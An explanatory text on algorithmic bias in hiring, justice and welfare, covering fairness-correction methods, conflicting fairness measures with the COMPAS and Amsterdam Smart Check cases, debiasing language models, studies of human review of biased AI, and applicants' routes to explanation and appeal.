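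### Before, during and after training

Bellamy, Dey and colleagues (2018), in *AI Fairness 360*, describe nine methods of correction, which act at different stages.

Before training a model, engineers can give some records more weight than others, or edit the records so that they reveal less about a protected trait. Suppose the men in an employer's records have longer unbroken careers than the women. One method adjusts the figures until both sexes have the same distribution of career lengths, without changing anyone's rank within their own sex. The woman with the longest career then gets the same figure as the man with the longest.

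Engineers can change a model's objective during training. In adversarial debiasing, they train a second model to predict each applicant's sex from the first model's predictions. They train the first model to predict hiring accurately while making the second model's guesses inaccurate. If the second model does no better than chance, it cannot infer an applicant's sex from the first model's predictions.

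Engineers can change a model's outputs after it has been trained. One method reverses some decisions close to the cut-off, where the model is least certain. With a cut-off of 0.5, a woman who scores 0.46 might get an interview while a man who scores 0.54 does not. This works even if the employer can't see inside the system, but it treats two people differently because of their sex. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids US employers to adjust employment test scores or set different cut-offs on the basis of race or sex.

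Bellamy and colleagues tried the methods on three well-known sets of records. On US census data about 45,222 people, reweighing, which changes how much each record counts, made predictions of income noticeably fairer by race and reduced accuracy only a little. Reversing decisions near the cut-off also made them fairer but reduced accuracy much more. Two other methods that adjust the outputs changed very little. On 1,000 German credit records, the results varied much more between random splits of the data, which makes it harder to tell whether a correction has worked. An employer with a few hundred past applicants would have the same difficulty.

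### Reweighing the hiring records

Reweighing goes back to Kamiran and Calders, who wanted to remove discrimination from training data without changing any labels. Each record gets the weight

w = P(group) × P(label) / P(group, label)

The numerator is how often a combination of group and label would occur if the two were unrelated, and the denominator is how often it actually occurs.

In the invented hiring example, 1,000 people applied from each of groups A and B, and the recruiters hired 320 from A and 200 from B. Each group makes up half of the records, and 520 of the 2,000 applicants, or 26%, have the label "hired". If group and label were unrelated, hired members of A would make up 0.5 × 0.26 = 13% of the records. They actually make up 16%, so each gets a weight of 0.13 / 0.16 = 0.81.

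| Records | Number | Weight | Number after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hired from A | 320 | 0.81 | 260 |
| Hired from B | 200 | 1.30 | 260 |
| Rejected from A | 680 | 1.09 | 740 |
| Rejected from B | 800 | 0.93 | 740 |

Both groups now have a weighted hiring rate of 26%. In training, a mistake about a hired member of group B counts 1.6 times as much as a mistake about a hired member of group A.

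But we can't tell from the weights which qualified people the recruiters wrongly rejected. The 800 rejected members of B include 200 who were qualified, yet all 800 keep the label "not hired" and get the same weight.

This limits what reweighing can do for the model that used postcodes. If the engineers retrain it with the weights, its scores for qualified applicants rise from 0.53 to 0.60 inside the postcode where most of B live, and fall from 0.77 to 0.73 outside it. An employer that hires at the predicted rates would then take about 286 people from A and 244 from B, which raises the selection-rate ratio from 0.74 to 0.85.

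With a cut-off at 0.6, however, the employer still hires 360 people from A and 40 from B after reweighing, because the new score inside the postcode is 0.597 before rounding. If the cut-off were 0.59, every qualified applicant would pass and the gap would disappear. An engineer who looked only at the weighted hiring rates would not know which result to expect.

Reweighing also requires engineers to know which group each person belongs to, even if the model never receives that information. Most applicants in the pymetrics data had not reported their race.

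### Three measures of fairness

The toolkit has 71 measures, and Bellamy and colleagues write that none is best in every context. Much of the debate concerns three of them. Suppose a court uses a program to flag defendants as likely to reoffend.

- Equal selection rates means that the program flags the same share of each group.
- Equal error rates means that the groups have the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate. The false positive rate is the share of people who would not reoffend but whom the program flags. The false negative rate is the share of people who would reoffend but whom it does not flag.
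- Equal predictive value means that, among the people the program flags, the same share of each group goes on to reoffend.

A defendant who would not reoffend has most reason to care about the false positive rate, because a false positive could send her to jail. A judge who reads the program's output may care more about predictive value, because a flag should mean the same thing for every defendant. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) argues that equal selection rates are hard to justify in this setting but better suited to hiring and university admissions.

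In hiring, the other two measures, error rates and predictive value, can also mislead because they depend on correct labels. If the labels are the past decisions of biased recruiters, a model that perfectly copied those decisions would satisfy both measures, with no errors and a predictive value of 100% for each group, and only its selection rates would differ between groups.

### Why the measures conflict

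Even with perfect labels, a program usually can't satisfy all three measures if the groups have different base rates. The base rate, *p*, is the share of a group that reoffends. FPR is the false positive rate, FNR is the false negative rate and PPV is the positive predictive value.

In a group of *N* people, *pN* reoffend, and the program correctly flags *pN*(1 − FNR) of them. These correct flags make up a share PPV of all flags. For every correct flag there are therefore (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, which makes *pN*(1 − FNR)(1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags altogether. Dividing by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who do not reoffend gives Chouldechova's formula:

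FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different values of *p*, their false positive rates must differ. The table shows this for two groups of 1,000 people, with a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.35 in both.

| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Correctly flagged | 325 | 195 |
| Wrongly flagged | 217 | 130 |
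| False positive rate | 43% | 19% |
| Share of the group flagged | 54% | 33% |

The program's flags are equally reliable in both groups, and it misses the same share of reoffenders in each. But someone who would not reoffend is more than twice as likely to be flagged if she belongs to the first group.

The court could require a false positive rate of 19% for both groups. To also keep the predictive value at 60%, the program would have to miss 72% of the people in the first group who reoffend, up from 35%. A better program might have a false positive rate of 19% and miss 35% of reoffenders in both groups, but then 78% of the people it flags in the first group would reoffend, compared with 60% in the second. The conflict disappears only in special cases, such as when the base rates are equal or the program never makes a mistake.

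### The COMPAS dispute

This conflict became widely known in 2016 because of COMPAS, the risk score that some US judges use before trial. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their arrests for new offences over the next two years. The reporters counted any score above 4 out of 10 as a prediction of reoffending.

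| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Predictive value | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that the COMPAS score was biased against Black defendants. Its maker, Northpointe, replied that the score was fair because its predictive value was about the same for Black and white defendants. Both sides were roughly right about the figures but disagreed about which ones mattered.

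Chouldechova showed that no adjustment could have satisfied both sides. In these data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so any score with equal predictive value must have unequal error rates. The gap in error rates was still large at a cut-off of 7, which some critics preferred to ProPublica's 4. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), which Sendhil Mullainathan wrote with two colleagues, reached a similar result for scores that don't have a cut-off.

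The mathematics does not show that COMPAS is fair. Chouldechova calculated that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the odds of a high-risk label were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. After she adjusted for age, sex, earlier offences and the seriousness of the charge, the odds were still 1.72 times as high.

The base rates are also uncertain, because the data record arrests rather than crimes. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that the police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If they catch Black offenders more often than white ones, some of the difference between the base rates of 51% and 39% comes from policing. ProPublica also kept some reoffenders in its data whom it should have excluded. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that this raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake affects the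 predictive values but has little effect on the error rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one", and the dispute supports this. A court that thinks the worst mistake is to jail someone who would not reoffend has a reason to equalise false positive rates. It could set different cut-offs for different groups, which Chouldechova thinks may be the best option in some cases. Another court would have a reason to reject different cut-offs if it thought people with the same risk should get the same treatment. Either court can use statistics to estimate whom its choice will harm and by how much.

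People may also make this choice without much thought. IBM's designers first asked users of the toolkit's online demonstration to pick a protected trait and a measure of bias. This overwhelmed even people familiar with AI, so the designers changed the demonstration to show five measures at once. An employer that leaves the setting to whichever engineer runs the software has delegated a moral decision, and the engineer may not realize they are making one.

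### Protecting two traits at once

Most people belong to several groups, and correcting for one trait may not help with another. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission faced this problem when they needed a fair AI system for an experiment on professionals who choose job applicants and borrowers (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, 2024). They collected data from 528 people in Italy and Germany, who added up numbers for pay and decided how much of a loan to return, and then trained models to predict who would do well.

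The researchers tried to use AI Fairness 360 to protect against gender and nationality bias together but could not get satisfactory results, so they removed both traits from the models' inputs. Accuracy fell from 91.7% to 84.5% for lending and from 91.3% to 84.5% for hiring. The loss is larger than it looks, because a program that gave everyone the most common label would already be right 70% of the time.

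One unsuccessful attempt with a small dataset doesn't show that the toolkit can't protect two traits. The simpler solution may not have removed all the bias either, since the models still used income and education, which can be proxies for gender or nationality.

A correction that removes bias for each trait separately can still leave bias against people with certain combinations of traits. Suppose a welfare program wrongly flags 20 of 100 Dutch men, 10 of 100 Dutch women, 10 of 100 migrant men and 20 of 100 migrant women for investigation. The rate is 15% for Dutch people, migrants, men and women alike, so testing either trait alone would show no bias. Yet migrant women are twice as likely as migrant men to face a needless investigation. Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised the city of Amsterdam, made this kind of objection to a real welfare system.

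### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In 2019, Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model to decide which welfare applications needed investigation. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit people's homes, and in more than half of cases they find nothing wrong. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and make fewer mistakes. It trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, using 15 facts about each applicant, such as their assets and earlier benefits, but not gender or nationality.

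The first version was biased against migrants by most measures, though not all. *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an analysis by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, gives these figures for applicants with and without Dutch nationality.

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of the group wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
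| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was more likely to be wrong when it flagged a Dutch person. Anyone who judged bias only by how often flags were correct could have called the model biased against the Dutch.

The city chose the second measure, the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Engineers then reweighted the training data, giving more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to people with non-Western ones among applications that had deserved investigation. They did the reverse among the other applications. People with non-Western nationalities had been almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged before the reweighting, and the rates for the two groups were almost equal afterwards.

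As a side effect, the correction widened the gap in the reliability of flags, as expected from the formula. Full-time parents already had a higher false positive rate than other applicants, and that gap grew too. The city nevertheless reported in *Researchworthiness*, the model's entry in the Algorithm Register, a Dutch government website, that the model treated groups more equally than city staff did on almost every sensitive trait.

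In 2023 the city tried Smart Check on nearly 1,600 real applications, and the bias reversed. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch people more often than non-Dutch people, and women 22% more often than men. Lighthouse Reports also found that the model led to more investigations and was hardly any better than caseworkers at choosing whom to investigate.

Nobody has fully explained the reversal. More than half of the training records were labelled "investigation-worthy", while caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of real applicants. This could explain why the model flagged too many people, but not why it flagged the wrong groups. Some of the reversal may be chance, since 1,600 applications are few once divided by nationality and outcome. The city's account is more favourable than the journalists'. According to its research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, the model seemed to work better than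 the old method and produced fewer false positives, but the analysis of bias was inconclusive.

According to both accounts, the city could not rule out discrimination. Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot for that reason in November 2023, and the city council later agreed. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

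The decision was reasonable given the city's promise not to discriminate, but it didn't give applicants an unbiased procedure. The city went back to its caseworkers, which Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, called "a bit like no decision". By the city's own analysis, the caseworkers had been more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch people.

Better statistics would not have satisfied everyone either. A council of up to 15 welfare recipients and advocates persuaded the city to drop age and other variables from the model, but in March 2022 the council asked the city to abandon the project. It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, too few to justify processing everyone's personal data this way. The city continued anyway, and elected councillors learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to start. By then, officials had chosen the measure of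 fairness and the groups to protect, and those choices were at least partly political.

### Correcting language models

Reweighing is of little use to an employer that screens résumés with a general-purpose language model, because the employer usually can't change the data the model learned from. The employer can change the instructions it gives the model, and the model's maker can train the model further or alter its internal workings.

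Telling a model to avoid bias is easy but unreliable. The models that Karvonen and Marks told not to discriminate still discriminated once the task was realistic, and GPT-4o kept most of its preference for its own summaries when Xu and colleagues told it to ignore who wrote them. Asking Qwen for reasons greatly weakened its preference for China, but a model's stated reasons can leave out the race or sex that changed its decision.

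Karvonen and Marks had more success by editing the models' internal computations. A language model turns a résumé into long lists of numbers as it processes the text. The researchers compared these numbers for texts that signalled different races or sexes, and found the direction in which they differed. They then set every applicant to the same neutral value along that direction. For example, if résumés with signs of a Black applicant average 3 along it and those with signs of a White applicant average −1, the edit sets both to 1. This leaves the other numbers, including those that represent skills, mostly unchanged.

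This usually reduced the gaps in interview rates, which had reached 12 percentage points, to less than 1 point, and always to less than 2.5. The models kept most of their ability on other tasks. Unlike deleting names, it also weakens the effect of proxies such as the name of a college. It has the best evidence of the corrections for language models described here.

However, the researchers could edit only models whose internal numbers they could access, so an employer that rents a closed model has to rely on its maker to do this. The edit also removes only the traits that somebody thought to look for. Removing a signal for race might leave a prejudice against a dialect, and it would probably do nothing about a preference for AI-written text. Removing information could also cause mistakes in other uses, since a medical model that can't represent a patient's sex might recommend the wrong dose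 of a drug.

Further training can overcorrect a bias. If post-training explains why many newer models favour Black or female applicants, as Gaebler and colleagues suspect, the makers reversed a bias much as Amsterdam did, though by a different mechanism. Overcorrection isn't inevitable, since GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol showed no significant bias, but their unstable shortlists could have hidden a small one. To find such a bias, an employer would have to score each résumé several times, average the results before comparing groups, and repeat the test whenever the maker updates the model.

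## Human review of biased outputs

An employer that can't be sure it has removed a bias may rely on human review to catch what remains. Most employers already use it in some form. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey in which only 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review in 2024. The EU's AI Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

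*Better together*, an article on the Act, reports that supporters hope human review will correct bias, make somebody answerable for the decision, and let a person show empathy and consider individual circumstances. Review might also restore legitimacy if a person really makes the decision, but only if that person already had the authority to make it. The parks clerk who broke into the payments system would have had no right to suspend claims even after personally reading each one.

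### What a reviewer has to do

To correct a biased output, a reviewer has to notice the bias, want to correct it and have the power to, without adding any bias of her own. Suppose a system wrongly rejects 100 qualified applicants and a reviewer checks every decision. She notices half of the wrong rejections, wants to correct 80% of those, and has the time and permission to correct half of those, so she corrects 20. If she also wrongly rejects 15 qualified people whom the system had accepted, the employer ends up with only five fewer wrong rejections.

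The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, similarly says in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that reviewers need a way to intervene, enough information to judge the output, real freedom to override it, and intentions that fit the job.

Organisations often give staff the power to override a system's output only on paper. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a program that sorted unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much help they got. Advisers could change the category, but the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) reports that they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidelines on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or forbade changes because they feared scrutiny from above.

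A reviewer may also be less independent than she thinks. For *Resume-ing Control* (2026), Surati, Bellini and Black interviewed 22 US recruiters who used generative AI. The recruiters believed they had the final say, but AI often wrote the job requirements, the criteria for scoring interviews and the summaries of candidates' answers. If a summary leaves out a candidate's best answer, a recruiter who reads only the summary can't notice the omission. The sample is small, and the recruiters described their work from memory, so the interviews don't show how often this changes a decision.

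### The Joint Research Centre experiment

In a European Commission Joint Research Centre study of human review, Gaudeul and colleagues recruited 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in the summer of 2023. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. The applicants were 528 people who had earlier added up numbers for pay and decided how much of a loan to return, so the researchers knew how each had performed. The professionals saw each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

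The researchers divided the professionals into three groups:

- 460 people decided without AI.
- 474 got advice from a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality, the researchers' solution after their trouble with the fairness toolkit.
- 477 got advice from a discriminatory system that used both traits. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

The advice included a grade for each characteristic and an overall grade. The discriminatory system might give a man two pluses for his gender and a woman two minuses for hers. The researchers told people which kind of system they had, and warned the third group that relying on their system might lead them to discriminate.

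The professionals relied only weakly on either system. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. They were no more likely to follow the fair system than the discriminatory one. Most of them would have earned significantly more by always following the advice, whichever system they had.

People relied only weakly on the AI, but it still changed whom they chose. Those who decided without AI favoured women. Those who used the fair system did not, and those who used the discriminatory system were biased against women. The discriminatory system also led people to discriminate against Italians, while the fair system did not reduce bias by nationality.

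A biased system can reverse which group a reviewer favours overall, even if its influence is small, as long as that influence always goes the same way. Suppose a reviewer choosing between equally good men and women picks the woman 52% of the time. If a system that favours men changes one choice in twenty from the woman to the man, the reviewer will pick the woman 47% of the time.

Before they saw any applicants, about half of the reviewers said they preferred men and 60% said they preferred Germans. People in each country tended to prefer their compatriots. Reviewers who said they preferred a type of applicant chose that type more often. This link was about equally strong in all three groups, so neither system weakened it.

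Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that people overrode the fair system to get applicants they preferred, and followed the discriminatory one more often when it agreed with them. The full report on the experiment, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), cites a study that found the same "selective reliance" in police officers, who followed AI advice when it matched their professional intuition. But the preferences of the professionals in the experiment mattered just as much without AI, so the advice doesn't seem to have made them act on their prejudices more than they otherwise would.

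Interviews with 13 of the participants suggest why even a fair-minded reviewer might not override a biased output. They saw themselves as representing their employer, and put its interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and feedback on whether their decisions had been right.

### People who followed a race-biased system

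In a University of Washington study, people followed a biased system much more closely. Wilson and colleagues recruited 575 US adults online to choose candidates for 16 occupations, and got usable data from 528 participants. In each task, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three people to interview. Two résumés belonged to White men and two to equally qualified men from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic). The fifth candidate was clearly unqualified, so a shortlist of qualified candidates had to contain two people from one group and one from the other.

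Participants did the first task without AI, then three more with simulated recommendations, which were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased, in random order. The neutral system recommended one candidate from each group. The severely biased system recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. The moderate bias was modelled on the preferences of three real language models, or on their reverse.

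The table gives the results for the eight well-paid occupations.

| AI recommendations | Shortlists with a White majority |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| Neutral | 49% |
| Moderately in favour of White candidates | 75% |
| Severely in favour of White candidates | 90% |
| Moderately in favour of the other group | 25% |
| Severely in favour of the other group | 9% |

People who chose alone showed almost no racial preference, while those who used a biased system largely adopted its preference, whichever group it favoured. When the bias was moderate, they favoured each group about as often as the system did. When the bias was severe, they followed it about 85% of the time in low-paid occupations.

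The 90% figure is a share of shortlists, and the effect on individual candidates was somewhat smaller. If 90% of shortlists contain two White candidates and one from the other group, and 10% contain the reverse, each White candidate has a 95% chance of an interview and each candidate from the other group has a 55% chance. The selection-rate ratio is 0.58, compared with almost 1 when people chose alone.

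According to HR Dive, Kyra Wilson, the study's lead author, said people accepted the AI's bias unless it was obvious. In this experiment the bias was hard to see, because each participant got severely biased recommendations only once. A system that picked two of the four qualified candidates at random would pick two from the same group a third of the time, so one lopsided recommendation doesn't prove bias. Real reviewers have a similar problem if they see only a few of a system's decisions, because somebody has to count many decisions to find a pattern of bias.

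People may also notice only the kinds of bias they expect. Some participants said the recommendations had not been important to their choices. When the severely biased system followed a stereotype, by recommending White men for well-paid jobs and other men for low-paid ones, these participants' choices changed by only 4% on average. When it did the opposite, their choices changed by 49%. The analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that a reviewer alert to discrimination against one group could easily miss discrimination against another.

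The evidence that training helps is weak. Some participants first took a test, of a kind employers use in bias training, that measured how strongly they associated race with social status. These participants chose candidates who defied the stereotype up to 13% more often, but none of the direct comparisons was statistically significant. Participants' test scores did not predict their choices either.

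### Why reliance differed so much

Comparing 55% with 90% exaggerates the difference between the two experiments, because the figures measure different things. The 55% is how often people chose the applicant with the higher grade from an unequal pair, while the 90% is how often a whole shortlist leaned towards the group the AI favoured. Still, people clearly relied on the AI to different degrees in the two experiments, and several differences in design could explain why.

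The qualified candidates in the American study were equally good, so participants had no reason to reject a recommendation. Applicants in the European study differed in education, income and interview scores, which the professionals cared about and could read quickly from a short table, while the American participants had four minutes to review five résumés. The Americans also received a flat fee, and the researchers deliberately did not mention bias to them, whereas the European professionals had money at stake and knew whether their system discriminated. Most of the Americans had little or no experience of hiring, but the European professionals chose applicants for a living.

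Since the experiments differed in all these ways at once, nobody can tell how much each difference mattered. Using equally matched candidates was probably important, because it is easy to let a recommendation break a tie. Real recruiters face both clear and close choices, so a recruiter might reject every absurd recommendation and still follow the system's bias whenever two applicants are close.

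### Recruiters who searched after seeing the AI's list

In the Danish study by Kaya and Bogers, recruiters contacted the most gender-balanced set of candidates when they first picked suitable people from the AI's list and then searched the database themselves for more.

| Candidates | Women's contact rate divided by men's |
|---|---|
| Top of the AI's list, if contacted automatically | 0.710 |
| Contacted from the AI's list | 0.791 |
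| Found by searching after seeing the list | 0.876 |
| All candidates contacted by recruiters who used the list | 0.854 |
| Contacted by recruiters who skipped the list | 0.813 |

The recruiters improved the balance a little when they chose from the list, and more when they searched beyond it. Searching matters because a reviewer who sees only the people a system recommends can reject some of them but can't select anyone else. In the postcode example with a cut-off of 0.6, the system passes 360 qualified people from group A and 40 from group B. A perfectly fair reviewer who reads only those 400 applications can't select any of the other 360 qualified people in group B.

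Balance was also better among the candidates recruiters examined more closely. Among candidates on the AI's list, the ratio was 0.650 for those whose summaries recruiters saw, 0.743 for those whose CVs they opened and 0.791 for those they contacted. Kaya and Bogers suggest that recruiters may have been aiming for diversity, perhaps without realising it. That would have been difficult because Jobindex hid names, photos and gender, although a CV can contain other clues.

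Recruiters chose when to look at the list, often based on how difficult the job seemed, so differences between the jobs may explain some of the results. To find out, Jobindex would have to hide the list for a random selection of jobs. Differences between recruiters seem to have mattered little, accounting for only 2.7% of the variation in gender balance.

The EDPS raises the possibility of reversing the order, so that reviewers make their own judgement before they see the system's. Some radiologists already work this way. This order seems better suited to judging one applicant at a time, because the score can't influence an opinion the reviewer has already recorded. It also lets the employer see how often reviewers change their minds to agree with the AI. None of these studies compared the two orders directly.

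### Bias that stays with the reviewer

A biased system could also affect how people judge later cases. Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot found evidence of this in experiments with 1,401 participants, published in December 2024 as *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*. In one experiment, people judged whether the faces in a group looked more sad or more happy on average. They said "sad" slightly too often, about 53% of the time. An AI trained on their answers output "sad" 65% of the time.

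New participants then answered each question themselves, saw the AI's answer and could change theirs. Over time, even their first answers shifted, from about 50% "sad" to 56%. So judging first doesn't fully protect reviewers, because they can gradually learn a bias from the AI answers they see afterwards.

In another of the experiments, one closer to hiring, participants chose which of several people was most likely to be a financial manager. After seeing AI-generated pictures of financial managers, most of which showed white men, they chose a white man about 38% of the time, up from 32%.

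In a 2023 study by Lucía Vicente and Helena Matute, volunteers checked images for signs of an invented disease with help from an AI system that repeatedly made the same kind of mistake. When the volunteers later worked without the system, they continued to make that mistake.

Whether this happens to professional recruiters is much less certain. Wilson and colleagues always put the task without AI first, so their study can't show any after-effect. In the Danish data, by contrast, recruiters who had just looked at a list that favoured men then found a more balanced set of candidates than recruiters who had skipped it. The balance also improved over the 27 months of the study, though the top of the AI's list became slightly more balanced too. Perhaps experienced recruiters learn a system's weaknesses and compensate for them, while people doing an unfamiliar task copy its mistakes.

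An accurate AI can also improve people's judgements, as it did in Glickman and Sharot's experiments. Gaudeul and colleagues cite research on recruitment in which AI helped close a gender gap, partly by correcting the evaluators' beliefs about women.

### Correcting decisions or moving the blame

Human review can make an organisation look careful without helping anyone. Between 2016 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt programme compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax data and sent debt notices when the two didn't match. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but according to the European Data Protection Supervisor, policies and performance targets rewarded them for volume instead of accuracy, and many notices went out without proper review.

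The EDPS warns against using reviewers as scapegoats, which it compares to blaming a plane crash on pilot error when the training or cockpit design was at fault. Reviewers can in turn blame the algorithm. Gaudeul and colleagues cite research in which people did not necessarily feel guilty about following a biased algorithm, apparently because they saw it as the responsible authority. A rejected job applicant may then find that neither the company nor the reviewer accepts responsibility.

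A high rate of agreement with the system doesn't prove that reviewers are careless. Spanish police followed the recommendations of VioGén, a program that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases, but the program may often have been right. An organisation can test whether reviewers catch mistakes by planting some. Airport security staff already take tests like this, in which software adds fake weapons to X-ray images and then shows staff whether they caught each one. An employer could similarly give a few strong applications wrongly low scores and check whether its recruiters override them.

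Explaining an AI's outputs to reviewers does not reliably help them catch its errors. The EDPS describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants with the help of AI. When the AI's advice was wrong, a simple explanation made their choices less accurate. Adding a second reviewer helps only if the two reviewers miss different outputs. If each independently catches 30% of biased outputs, together they catch 51%, but if both miss the same ones, they still catch only 30%.

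The best experimental evidence here favours correcting the system before anyone reviews its outputs. In the Joint Research Centre experiment, professionals using the fair system showed no gender bias, while those using the discriminatory one became biased against women despite the warning. Once the system is corrected, an employer can let recruiters search beyond its list, for which the Danish study provides some support. Gaudeul and colleagues also recommend monitoring the final decisions and the reasons people give for overriding the AI, because a fair system can still lead to biased decisions if its users are biased. Their experiment supports the need for monitoring but didn't test how well it works.

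Checking only a sample of decisions is cheaper and can reveal a pattern that no single reviewer would see. But the EDPS points out that such checking often comes too late for the people in the sample and may never help people outside it.

Timing is also a problem in the benefits office, where the city suspends payment until an officer has checked the claim, so a wrongly flagged household goes without money in the meantime even if the officer is perfect. The officer can make the decision on the city's behalf if the city keeps paying during the check and she has time to read the claim and permission to disagree with the score. If she has to clear 200 claims in an eight-hour day, she has less than two and a half minutes for each, and the program's cut-off of 70 will determine most of the outcomes.

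## Reasons, appeal and liability

No institution can promise that its decisions are free of bias, whether people or software make them. A judge may be prejudiced, for example, but the defendant hears the charge, gets reasons and can appeal to other judges. Some people think AI-assisted decisions can likewise be legitimate if the person affected knows that the institution used AI, gets reasons, can challenge the result and can hold somebody responsible for mistakes.

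*When is automated decision making legitimate?* quotes the legal scholar Katherine Strandburg, who argues that institutions must give reasons because human decision-makers are inscrutable and prone to bias. If she is right, bias is a reason to demand explanations and appeals, and it makes a decision illegitimate only when these are missing or don't work. But explanations and appeals can't give authority to someone who lacks it. The parks clerk who broke into the payments system could have sent every household reasons and an appeal form, and would still have had no right to suspend anyone's benefit.

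### One applicant's challenge

Suppose Rosa, a nurse who trained in Manila, applies to a hospital that scores applicants from 0 to 5 and reads only applications that score 4 or above. She deserves 4.5. The software misreads the layout of her CV and records a two-year gap when she was working at a clinic, so it takes off a point. It takes off another point for her nursing certificate because its training data included hardly any certificates like hers. She scores 2.5 and gets a rejection email.

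Rosa first needs to be told that software scored her. Otherwise, she will probably assume that somebody read her application and preferred other people. Being told doesn't reveal the bias, but it gives her a reason to ask about the score.

She then asks for an explanation, and the hospital replies that she had a gap in her work history and a "low qualification match". Both statements accurately describe what lowered her score. But the second makes the bias sound like a fact about Rosa, when the problem is that the model has almost no information about her certificate. A better explanation would include what would have changed the result. If the hospital told her that the same CV with a domestic certificate would have scored 3.5, she could see how much her certificate had lowered her score and ask why.

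Next she has the hospital correct her data. It fills in the missing two years and her score rises to 3.5, which is still too low. She can't correct the other point in the same way, because the record of her certificate is accurate. The fault is in the weight the model gives the certificate, which a right to correct personal data doesn't usually cover.

So Rosa appeals. A reviewer who knows Philippine nursing qualifications may see at once that the score is wrong, but one who doesn't may trust the 3.5. The experiments on human review suggest that reviewers often do this when candidates are close. The reviewer also needs permission to consider evidence the software ignored, such as a letter from her former ward manager.

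If Rosa wins, the hospital still has to find a remedy. It may have filled the job weeks ago, so the best it can offer might be money or an interview for the next vacancy. And if the model undervalued 40 other nurses' certificates, a remedy for Rosa alone doesn't help them. The hospital may also blame the vendor, and the vendor may reply that the hospital chose the cut-off. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* warns that software can spread responsibility in this way until no one seems to have made the decision.

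### What one refusal can't show

Rosa could spot the missing two years because she knows her own career, but she has no similar way to spot bias because she sees only her own refusal.

Suppose the system passes 40% of qualified nurses who trained at home. If it treats qualified foreign-trained nurses equally, each has a 60% chance of refusal. If it is biased and passes only 20% of them, the chance is 80%. If Rosa initially puts the probability of bias at 50%, one refusal should raise it only to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.6), or about 57%.

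Ten cases aren't enough either. If two of ten qualified foreign-trained nurses passed, the result could be chance, because an unbiased system would pass two or fewer about one time in six. But if 20 of 100 passed, an unbiased system would do that badly less than one time in ten thousand. Somebody therefore has to audit the system by comparing its results across many people, which requires the rejected applications as well as the successful ones.

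Audits also need appeals, because an auditor who compares only men with women and Black applicants with white ones will never notice the nursing certificates. A complaint from Rosa could lead the auditor to check them.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Netherlands had courts, data-protection law and a formal right to object when its tax authority wrongly pursued parents over childcare benefits. The government first estimated that there were about 26,000 victims, but has since recognised more than 40,000.

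From 2013 the authority used a risk-scoring model to help choose which claims officials should check. One input was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and applicants without it got higher risk scores. According to Amnesty International's report *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the official who checked a high-scoring claim got no information about why the model had flagged it. The model was only one source of suspicion, and officials also investigated whole groups of parents, including more than 200 families who used one childminding agency in Eindhoven.

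If a parent under suspicion couldn't prove that she had paid her full share of the childcare costs, the authority reclaimed the entire benefit. A parent who had received €10,000 and couldn't account for €300 might have to repay all €10,000. Many families owed tens of thousands of euros, and some lost their homes.

The protections for parents failed at several points. Officials often sent letters without explaining what parents had done wrong or which document was missing. Some parents who asked for their files got pages of blacked-out text. Parents could appeal, but until October 2019 this was of little use. The country's highest administrative court accepted that the law required full repayment, so even a careful judge had to apply the same harsh rule as the official and would usually uphold the demand.

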